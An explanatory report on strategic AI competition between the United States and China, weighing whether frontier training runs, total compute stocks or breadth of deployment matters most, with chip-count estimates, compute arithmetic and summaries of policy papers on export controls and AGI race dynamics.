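# Whether frontier training, total compute or breadth of deployment matters most in strategic AI competition

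## What compute, deployment and frontier training mean

Strategic AI competition is the rivalry among states, and among the companies based in them, for the economic, military and political advantages that AI may bring. Analysts and officials disagree about what gives a country the edge. Some point to its ability to train the most capable models, others to the total computing power it can use, and others to how widely its economy, armed forces and foreign customers use AI. All three depend on the same industry and mostly the same chips.

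### One kind of chip, three kinds of work

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters. Setting these parameters and using the model both take an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Companies do this arithmetic on AI chips, processors that carry out many multiplications and additions at once. The computing power these chips supply is usually called "compute". Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks the industry, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading AI chips.

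A training run sets a model's parameters from data. For a large model, this takes many linked chips weeks or months. The company first does research experiments, which consist of small trial runs, producing artificial training data, and training whole models that it never releases. Inference is running a trained model to answer questions or do work. It includes every chatbot reply and every step taken by an AI agent, which is a model that carries out long tasks with software tools.

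Final training runs get most of the attention but a small part of the R&D compute budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the runs behind their released models. The runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The sample is small, and the error bars are wide. These are also shares of spending, and the runs' share of operations is probably higher, because chips sit idle between experiments and during debugging. Still, treating a company's whole "training" budget as the cost of one model may overstate that cost by a factor of four to ten.

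Inference takes a share of compute comparable to that of research and development. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

The same chip can often handle both training and inference. Google used the same TPU designs for both for years, then introduced a separate chip for each in April 2026 (Quartz, 2026). In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, explains that training benefits from raw arithmetic speed and fast links between chips, while inference for users who need fast responses benefits from memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. But both new chips "can run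 various workloads", he adds, and specialization mainly improves efficiency. Microsoft (2025) likewise told investors that it was building a "fungible fleet" for every stage from early training to inference.

In some cases, contracts limit the movement of chips between inference and research more than engineering does. When a cloud company serves OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to its own customers, the developer may be unable to move those chips to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A government that wanted a larger training run could in principle take chips away from inference, but some customers would lose service.

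### Counting compute

Engineers rate a chip by how many arithmetic operations it can perform per second, usually written FLOP/s. To add up chips of different kinds, analysts convert them into multiples of one well-known chip. Epoch AI uses the Nvidia H100 and counts a newer Nvidia GB200 chip as 2.53 H100 equivalents. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Doubling the number of bits makes the arithmetic more precise but roughly halves the speed, so the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The think tank IFP compares a chip that Nvidia might sell to China with the more recent Nvidia B300, and a B300 equivalent is the compute of one B300.

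These conversions are based on specifications, so they can miss much of the growth in capacity to run AI. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity, measured in operations per second, grew 2.6-fold.

A stock of chips also differs from the work the chips do over time. The stock is a rate, so many operations per second at best. The work depends on how long the chips run and how near they come to their peak speed:

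operations performed = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would be about the size of the one behind xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed as the largest known as of July 2026. A company with 200,000 H100s, using 16-bit numbers and achieving 30% of peak speed, would perform about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and finish the run in 98 days. With half as many chips, it would take twice as long. Either way, the run would take roughly 470 million chip-hours and cost between $0.7 billion and $1.4 billion at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

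ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of China's national stock of compute, one based on chip supply and the other on chip demand. Both came out near 2.8 million H100 equivalents, a figure the report describes as reliable only to within a factor of ten. If all those chips ran all year, the training run in the example would use about 2% of their time. Adding experiments in the proportions that Denain and Wu found would bring the total to between 8% and 20%.

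But chips do not all run all year. The demand-side estimate in ChinaTalk first calculated that the work Chinese models seemed to require would take at least 558,000 H100 equivalents, then reached 2.8 million by assuming that the fleet as a whole was only 20% utilized. The rest would be in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online. At that rate, the single run takes nearly a tenth of the chip-hours in use. Worldwide, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

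This kind of arithmetic underlies the idea of a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a country can train a given class of model and extra compute adds little to that ability. (Lawmakers use the same phrase for the size of training run at which legal duties begin.) The threshold for a frontier model keeps rising, since Epoch AI estimates that training compute for such models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A large run also needs linked chips, so a country whose chips sit in many small, unconnected sites may have enough compute in total but be unable to train the model.

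### How chips reach their users

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes three main steps in making an AI chip: design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design chips. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC fabricates them for nearly all of these companies except Huawei. The most advanced lithography machines, which etch the circuits, come only from the Dutch company ASML. In packaging, TSMC combines the processor with high-bandwidth memory. That memory comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and was perhaps the tightest bottleneck in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Other firms mount the finished chips in servers and install the servers in data centers.

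Because each step has so few suppliers, governments can apply export controls there, which are rules that restrict the sale of chips, chipmaking tools or access to them across borders. The United States has applied these controls to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022, and as a result Huawei has its chips made through a separate supply chain.

Companies often rent the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly everything from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Companies can also rent chips across borders, so "a country's compute" can mean the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies can use from anywhere. These three totals may differ widely.

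Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Likely uses of the rest include smaller developers' models, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and models for video, biology and robotics.

### Frontier models and their spread

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far. Analysts usually judge capability by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They express the gap between two countries as a capability lag, the time between one country's best model reaching a given level and the other's reaching it.

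Followers can shorten the lag in ways that leaders can't use. They can read published research, or just learn that something is possible and concentrate on it. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude for this purpose. If most of the cost of a frontier model goes to finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from others may reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost.

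Deployment means making a trained model available to users, and diffusion is the spread of a technology among users, firms, sectors and countries. A developer can deploy a model in a day, but diffusion tends to take much longer because firms have to find uses for the model and change how they work. People who stress diffusion usually regard AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves over time and is useful in most sectors, as electricity is.

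The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can run it. Because users supply the inference compute, a developer with few chips of its own can still gain many users abroad. Chinese companies have released many of their models this way and have competed hard on price, as JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes.

### Three views and several ideas of winning

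The United States and China are the main case because no other country comes close to either across the full range of inputs. JPMorganChase calls the competition "fundamentally a two-country race" and puts installed data center capacity, for all uses and not only AI, at 53.7 gigawatts in the United States, 31.9 in China and 11.9 in the European Union. American companies lead in frontier models and advanced chips, while China has a large supply of engineers, cheap models, abundant electricity and a strong position in minerals and electrical equipment. The bank also thinks that Washington is betting on the frontier and Beijing on deployment at scale, so comparing the two countries is the closest available test of the rival theories. The test is imperfect because the United States relies heavily on suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

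Proponents of the frontier view think the ability to train the most capable models decides the competition. They expect the best model to bring advantages that a rival cannot get by using a weaker one more widely.

On the total-compute view, all the compute a country can use determines how well it competes, so every additional chip helps. More chips allow more experiments, more companies at the frontier and more AI work of every kind, even when a rival country's best model is just as good.

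On the diffusion view, how widely and how well people and institutions use AI matters most. A cheaper, slightly weaker model used in most firms and public offices would therefore be worth more than a better one that few people have learned to use.

Part of the disagreement is about the goal of the competition. One goal is economic growth. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary that takes the total-compute view, likens AI systems to "virtual employees" whose number depends on the chips available to run them. Another goal is military advantage, including the ability to find weaknesses in an opponent's software. A third is influence abroad, because a country that supplies other countries' AI can shape their technical standards and their rules on data. A fourth is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, here meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly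 everything. According to JPMorganChase, the Biden administration leaned toward restricting China's access because it assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China got there first.

How people measure national power in AI tends to depend on the goal they have in mind. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) starts from a broad idea of national power, with diplomatic, informational, military and economic instruments. It proposes measuring a nation's power in AI by its total compute and by the number of frontier models it has in the newest generation, in the last three generations and overall. These measures draw on both the frontier view and the total-compute view. They don't include how many firms or ministries use the models, which a holder of the diffusion view would want to see first.

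People can therefore agree on the facts and still rank the factors differently. RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but argued that the United States would stay ahead because it had much more compute. Someone who holds the frontier view could accept both statements and conclude that the United States was about to lose the lead that mattered. Someone who holds the diffusion view could also accept them, but ask how many American factories and hospitals were using the models. The RAND commentary itself suggests that the true measure of leadership may be deploying and integrating AI at scale, which is close to the diffusion view's test. The compute and diffusion views differ less about the goal than about whether a shortage of chips or slow organizational change holds a country back. Their disagreement with the frontier view is more often about time. A six-month lead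 may matter a great deal to someone who expects AGI within a few years, but much less if AI spreads over decades, as electricity did.

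## The view that frontier training decides the contest

People who hold the frontier view think a lead of a few months matters a lot because they expect some new models to bring sudden jumps in what a country can do. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a vice president at RAND, asked US senators to consider an AI company announcing that its next model can do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. Mitre warned that AGI might give its first owner a decisive "wonder weapon".

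### From a better model to a national advantage

The argument begins with the claim that only the best models can do certain things. This isn't obvious, because more training compute usually improves models smoothly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrated this with round numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

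But smooth progress on single steps can produce a sudden improvement on long tasks. Suppose breaking into a well-defended network takes 50 steps, and one failed step ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed in about three attempts out of five.

A rival with only the weaker model but plenty of chips could try 200 times. If the attempts were independent, it would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts help when failures do little harm and someone can tell which attempt succeeded, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. They work badly when the first failure alerts the defender. So the case for frontier training is strongest for tasks that allow few tries, and much weaker where extra compute allows more tries.

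The argument next holds that the first country with such a capability gains something valuable from it. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, gives as its military example the company's own Claude Mythos, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. The gain could also be economic, since customers tend to prefer the more capable model. It could also come through research, if the model shortens work on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials or helps build its own successor, though researchers have only begun to test how much AI speeds up AI research.

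The leader must then use the advantage before rivals catch up. The time available is roughly the capability lag minus the time it takes to put the model to work. With a lag of six months and a month of preparation, the leader has the capability to itself for five months. If preparation takes a year, the leader has no such period. Anthropic expects a government to field new military capabilities "in weeks, not years". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the objection that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Both can be right, because an intelligence agency might run a new hacking tool on its own servers within weeks, while a missile defense system takes much longer to build.

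If all these steps hold, the contest depends mainly on whether and when a country can train such a model. Chips that no frontier project can use matter much less, and so do firms that adopt AI after the rival has caught up.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than the present rivalry. Rendall and colleagues list the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, among the writers who argued that the first to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could take over the world. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied the idea to the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

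Aschenbrenner's main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and it was dug in. An American-led coalition of roughly equal size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

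A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. At that rate, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, but a lead of three months equals only two and a half years. A lead of a few months would decide the contest only if progress were far faster than that, or if the first superhuman systems could disable an opponent's forces almost at once. Aschenbrenner considers both plausible and suggests that superhuman hacking alone might be enough.

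He thought the United States could lose, because China could make good enough chips on an older manufacturing process, build power plants faster than the Americans and steal the algorithms, or even the finished model. In this account a country could lose a training lead through poor security as easily as through a shortage of chips. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the essay's forecasts with later events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected governments to tighten security, but looser export controls and commercial deals followed.

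Later in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accepted much of the reasoning behind that proposal but rejected its conclusion. They distinguished two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralize those deterrents too, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher. A state that automated AI research might reach such a position first and keep it for years or indefinitely.

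But if sole possession of superintelligence would leave rivals at the owner's mercy, they have strong reason to stop the project before it is finished. They could bribe insiders to tamper with the model, hack the training run or strike the data center. Burying the data center for protection would make it take three to five times as long to build. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. On their account, a country with the chips and skill to build a decisive model might still never get to use one. They also depart from a pure frontier view on economics, where they expect power to depend on the number of chips a country has as well as the capability of its models.

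People who accept the frontier argument disagree about what a country has to do to stay in contention. Some think it has to cross a threshold once, others think it has to keep up with a rising threshold, and others think it is in a race where only the order of arrival matters. Different evidence would refute each version.

### A threshold that a country crosses once

Amodei gave the clearest statement of the view that chips matter because a country needs enough of them to cross a one-time threshold. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be bipolar. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would be alone with such models for at least a while,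 and might make their lead last by using the models to build better AI.

Crossing the threshold also settles little in his bipolar world, where both sides have done so. Amodei thought that China, with equally good models, might still take a commanding lead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. Frontier training would then decide the contest only if one side failed at it. Otherwise the outcome would depend on the kinds of strength central to the other two views.

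This version would be wrong if a country that fell short of the threshold suffered no serious disadvantage, or if better models kept shifting the balance long after both countries had crossed it. Both tests require agreement on where the threshold lies. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, objects that AGI has no clear definition. Without one, a believer can always reply that a model that changed little was not yet AGI. Amodei at least named a level of ability, a number of chips and a date, so people can check much of his forecast by the end of 2027.

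### A threshold that keeps rising

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the think tank CSIS, then-senior fellow Barath Harithas argued that compute should be the main unit of measurement in the technological competition. He distinguished this from the total-compute view: "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." On this account, the main question is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one of its labs to match the best American ones.

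The paper dates from around the start of 2025, so its chip counts are projections. Using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Harithas expected the United States to have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million (or 4.8 million, in another passage). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. It includes a projected 1.9 million chips from Huawei and about 2.7 million weakened chips designed for the Chinese market, 1.9 million of which were projected deliveries for 2024 and 2025. Harithas points out that counting chips one for one understates the American advantage.

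Even so, he thought this threefold lead decided little in the short run, and he compared it to nuclear deterrence. A state with a few hundred warheads that would survive an attack can deter a state with thousands, because the larger arsenal does not protect its owner from retaliation. In the same way, China could do without parity in chips as long as it had a critical mass. Harithas judged that China could already match the largest American cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips at xAI in Memphis, and could possibly keep up as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000.

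The comparison weakens over time. The number of warheads needed to deter an attack changes slowly, whereas CSIS expects the minimum number of chips for a frontier model to rise from about 25,000 for GPT-4 in 2023 to millions by 2030. Reaching two million would require the number of chips in a training run to grow by about 87% a year, on top of any improvement in the chips themselves. Harithas expects China's mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips to fail at that scale. He says export controls are meant to raise the minimum until such improvised strategies collapse.

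Two million chips as fast as Nvidia's GB200 would equal about five million H100s, nearly twice ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's whole stock. The limit Harithas describes is therefore plausible, even though his own projection of 4.6 million chips is already in the "millions". The comparison can't show more than that, because ChinaTalk's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. China would also have to link the chips. Its National Unified Computing Power Network is meant to pool compute across the country like an electrical grid, and Harithas mentions reports that Chinese developers already train models across several data centers. If that method works well at large scale, a country's scattered chips become more useful for frontier training than his emphasis on huge clusters suggests.

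The forecasting group AI Futures described a similar concentration in the spring of 2025. According to its *Why America Wins*, the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives the same shares for the performance of chip clusters in May 2025. But the American chips were spread across many companies. Google, which probably had the most compute, had around 15% of the world total and did not use all of it for AI.

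In the group's scenario, Beijing starts pooling chips in 2026 and gives a single national project 10% of the world's compute, two-thirds of China's total. The leading American company has 15% to 20%. So although the United States has five times as much compute as China, its best project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's, and China stays three to six months behind through 2028. If the United States pooled its chips to the same degree, its project would have half the world's compute, five times as much as China's project.

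AI Futures doubts that China could make up the difference with talent. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra researchers would soon be waiting for chips. In the group's model, near-superintelligent AIs, each as productive as the best human researchers, enlarge the pool of research talent a thousandfold, but progress becomes only 25 times faster. A Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would therefore make little difference. This result comes from a model and depends on how much experiments need large amounts of compute.

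Harithas and AI Futures disagree about how a longer contest would affect China. AI Futures expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, but concedes that China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s, when Chinese factories might make advanced chips in large numbers. Harithas thinks China can cope for now but will struggle later, because the minimum compute needed for frontier training will have risen. Who is right depends on whether China's supply of good chips grows faster than the largest training runs.

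The rising-threshold version would fail if the minimum stopped rising, or if projects far below it kept matching the leaders. It would also fail if Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were right that China has enough compute and this remained true for future models. A cheap model alone would not refute it. Amodei argues that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend as much as before and get a better model. A follower can then reach last year's level at a low price while the frontier moves on. He judged DeepSeek-V3, a strikingly cheap Chinese model, to be close to American models seven to ten months older.

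A little evidence suggests that the minimum may not be rising as steadily as this version requires. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, though the model was already a year old. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by then. But developers publish few such figures, and some have probably trained larger models without saying so.

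### A race in which only the order of arrival matters

If the first country to reach some level of AI can shut out the others, it makes no difference how far ahead it was or how many chips it had. Aschenbrenner comes close to this position when he suggests that mere months could decide the outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* analyzes the logic with game theory. In this 2026 model, two states choose whether to race, and their choices depend on the gap between their capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about the technology. The temptation to cut corners on safety is greatest when the two states are nearly level, but it is weak if coming first brings little.

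Anthropic holds a milder version, in which the length of the lead matters as well as who has it. It describes two scenarios for 2028, when it expects AI to be transforming economies and the balance of power. In the scenario it wants, the United States tightens controls on chips and stops Chinese labs from distilling American models. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match the abilities of a new 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. In the scenario it fears, Chinese labs keep getting chips and distilling American models, and their own models are only a few months behind. Anthropic puts the lead in May 2026 at "at least several months". If that means six months, its goal is to double or quadruple the lead. The company competes with Chinese developers and would profit from the restrictions it recommends.

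Anthropic calls the intelligence of models the most important of four fronts, the others being domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience, but says that intelligence alone is not sufficient. In the scenario it fears, China's models are still slightly worse than America's, but China gains the upper hand by putting them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. This is the argument for the diffusion view, even though Anthropic's account is one of the main statements of the frontier view. Anthropic also expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line, so a lead would need constant renewal.

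Critics of the stronger version say that winning the race would bring less power than its supporters expect. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of an opponent's weapons at the first attempt, without having tested the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and swarms of tiny drones to overcome such measures. Fearon's argument seems stronger as long as a few surviving warheads are enough to deter, because the attacker would then need near-perfect success. But it applies mainly to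 the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A country could keep its deterrent and still lose heavily in cyberspace, conventional war or trade.

Winning the race to the frontier also matters less if rivals can copy the winner. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman write that even a narrow lead could prove decisive if superintelligence is possible and hard to imitate. If it is easy to imitate, the leader's advantage may be brief, although its rivals would be vulnerable in the meantime. And if AI progress levels off for a while, they add, spreading the technology becomes a better use of money than enormous training runs. Sullivan and Feldman also ask whether China is racing for the frontier at all. Rendall and colleagues think China does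 not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, in which case the United States could get there first without an emergency effort.

The best test of the order-of-arrival version is what countries gain from their leads. If one country repeatedly has an important capability to itself for six months or a year, and its rival catches up each time with no lasting loss of security, markets or technological position, each episode should lower confidence that arriving first is decisive. These episodes would not settle the matter, since the decisive capability might be the next one. Anyone who relies on this version should therefore be able to say in advance which capability would decide the contest and how long a country would need to have it alone.

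Governments may act on this belief before anyone can test it. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, points out that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do. Leaders who fear that a rival is about to gain the power to disarm them could launch a preventive attack, even if no such power is possible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, therefore advise the United States against an all-out race. They recommend that it make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could withstand coming second.

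## The view that total compute decides it

Lennart Heim argued in a 2025 RAND commentary that a country with many more chips to run its models on may do more with AI than its rival, even if it comes second in training.

Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with one production line can make an excellent product, but it can't make many and has little room to try out new ones. A manufacturer with ten factories can experiment and spread its fixed costs over far more units. Similarly, a country with few chips can put enough of them into one high-priority project to build a model as good as anyone's. But fewer of its companies reach the frontier, they train fewer models at a time, and they serve fewer users at home and abroad. Heim concludes that export controls can hold back an industry more easily than a single training run. On this account, one excellent Chinese model is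 weak evidence that the controls have failed.

Suppose a developer needs the equivalent of 250,000 H100 chips for the experiments and training behind a frontier model, and each country gives half its chips to such work. A country with the equivalent of 1 million H100s can support two developers, while a country with 10 million can support twenty. The country with fewer chips may well produce the best model of the year. But if one of its two developers chooses the wrong way to train its next model, the country has only one other developer to rely on.

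If the requirement then rises to 600,000 chips, the smaller country can't support even one developer, while the larger can still support eight. The smaller country's shortage of total compute has then become a shortage of frontier compute. Heim allows for this, noting that AI training went from using two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025, and he expects the controls to hurt more if the trend continues. Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, with higher energy use and harder engineering. David Feith of the Hudson Institute distinguishes less sharply between the two kinds of shortage, since larger models, more experiments and wider deployment all depend on vast amounts of advanced compute.

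Heim expected Chinese models to match American models in 2025, but they still trail. In November 2026, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. A chip shortage may slow even the flagship model more than the factory comparison suggests, although other factors could also explain the lag.

### Counting AI workers

A rough formula gives the number of Heim's "virtual employees" that a country can run at once:

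AI workers = (chips × operations per second × utilization × share given to inference) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per worker)

The top line is the number of operations per second actually used to run models, and the bottom line is the number that one worker needs. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three-quarters of an English word. To write one token, a model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses.

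Suppose a country has 1 million H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses half of them for inference at 10% of that speed. It then has 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for inference. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, it needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so an AI worker writing 50 tokens per second needs 10¹³ operations per second. The country can therefore run 5 million AI workers. Because they work all 168 hours of the week, they put in as many hours as 21 million people with 40-hour jobs.

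That total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. "Worker" is also a loose unit, since 50 tokens per second is more than 2,000 words a minute, and much of that text may be reasoning that nobody reads.

Comparisons between countries are more reliable than absolute counts of AI workers. If both countries run the same model at the same speed, the operations per token and the tokens per second cancel, along with any errors in them. The ratio of workers is then the ratio of compute stocks, multiplied by the ratios of utilization rates and inference shares. If those rates and shares are also equal, a country with ten times the compute has ten times the workers. Heim's claim of a tenfold American advantage in AI employees depends on these assumptions.

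The share of compute each country gives to inference can change the result a lot. If the smaller country gives 80% of its chips to inference and the larger one 40%, a ten-to-one advantage in compute yields only five times as many workers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers the opposite case, where the larger country gives the greater share to deployment. Parrack assumes that the United States has nine times as much compute as China and that China puts half of its compute into research and development. If the United States matched only that amount, it would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for deployment. This assumes that the United States matches China's research only once. If five American companies each matched it separately, the remaining advantage would be 13 to one.

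The formula also leaves out how good each worker is. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar calculation for the whole world. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many Nvidia GB300 chips or equivalents could be built, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Running nonstop on today's most capable models, these agents would supply as many hours of work as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware would supply as many hours as about 8 billion full-time employees.

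So the choice of model changes the count by a factor of 11 to 57, more than most estimates of the compute gap between the United States and China. A country with a tenth of the chips could match its rival's number of workers by running a model that needs less compute. Those weaker workers may be just as good at sorting documents, but if only the best model can do a task, a billion of them may not make up for it, so counting AI workers makes sense only for models that can do the same work.

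### How large the American advantage is

In December 2026, Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan of the think tank IFP published *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, with estimates for the end of that year. The estimates depend on which chips one counts and which of their properties one measures.

| What is compared | United States to China | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Compute located in each country | about 11 to 1 | What each government can reach directly |
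| Compute by the user's country | about 8 to 1 | All the AI work each country's users can do |
| Compute of the top five developers on each side | about 10 to 1 | Experiments and large training runs |
| Memory bandwidth of those developers | about 6 to 1 | Running models for users and agents |

The first two ratios differ because chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count as foreign by location but Chinese by user. If the American total were the same on both counts, Chinese users would have about 38% more compute than there is in China. That gap may shrink, because Nvidia now limits how much capacity its cloud partners can rent to Chinese customers (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

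The developers' ratio leaves out the chips that all other companies use. It comes closer to measuring what matters on the frontier view, though it adds together the chips of five companies that don't pool them.

The memory ratio is lower because of the kind of chips China has. Nvidia designed its H20 to comply with American export limits on arithmetic speed, and it performs only about 15% as many operations per second as an H100. But it has more memory and higher bandwidth, meaning it can fetch data from that memory faster. A developer with many H20s therefore looks much stronger when analysts measure bandwidth than when they count operations. The two developer ratios together imply that the leading Chinese developers have about 1.7 times as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as the leading American ones.

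Other recent estimates are of the same order. Wang gives roughly seven to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which is also about seven to one. Heim's text gives "roughly 10 times", but the accompanying chart gives 77% and 12%, a ratio of 6.4.

Agreement among these estimates is only limited reassurance, because they are based on partial records of who bought what, and one mistake or evasion can be large compared with China's whole stock. Heim describes how TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, enough for the computing power of about a million H100s. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, which would be roughly another million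 if they were all H100s. ChinaTalk's central estimate for the whole country was 2.8 million. It seems safe to conclude that the United States has several times as much compute as China, but whether the multiple is six or eleven is much less certain.

### How quickly the stocks change

A country's stock of compute can change greatly in one year because the industry is growing so fast. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect only a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

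At this pace, the compute a country adds soon matters more than the compute it already has, so a long American head start in buying chips gives only brief protection. Suppose the United States starts a year with ten units of compute and China with one, and the United States adds 16 units, growing its stock 2.6-fold. In October 2025 IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. At that ratio, the American advantage in the example would grow from 10 to 1 to about 17 to 1 by the end of the year. IFP expected a ratio of less than four if Nvidia could sell China its B30A chip. Even at four, the advantage would fall to about 5 to 1.

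China's own factories are still far behind. Feith cites IFP estimates of 6.89 million B300 equivalents for American production in 2026 and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, which makes the American figure 43 to 111 times as large. It covers chips that American companies design, though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. It also estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, over two-thirds of ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the compute in China.

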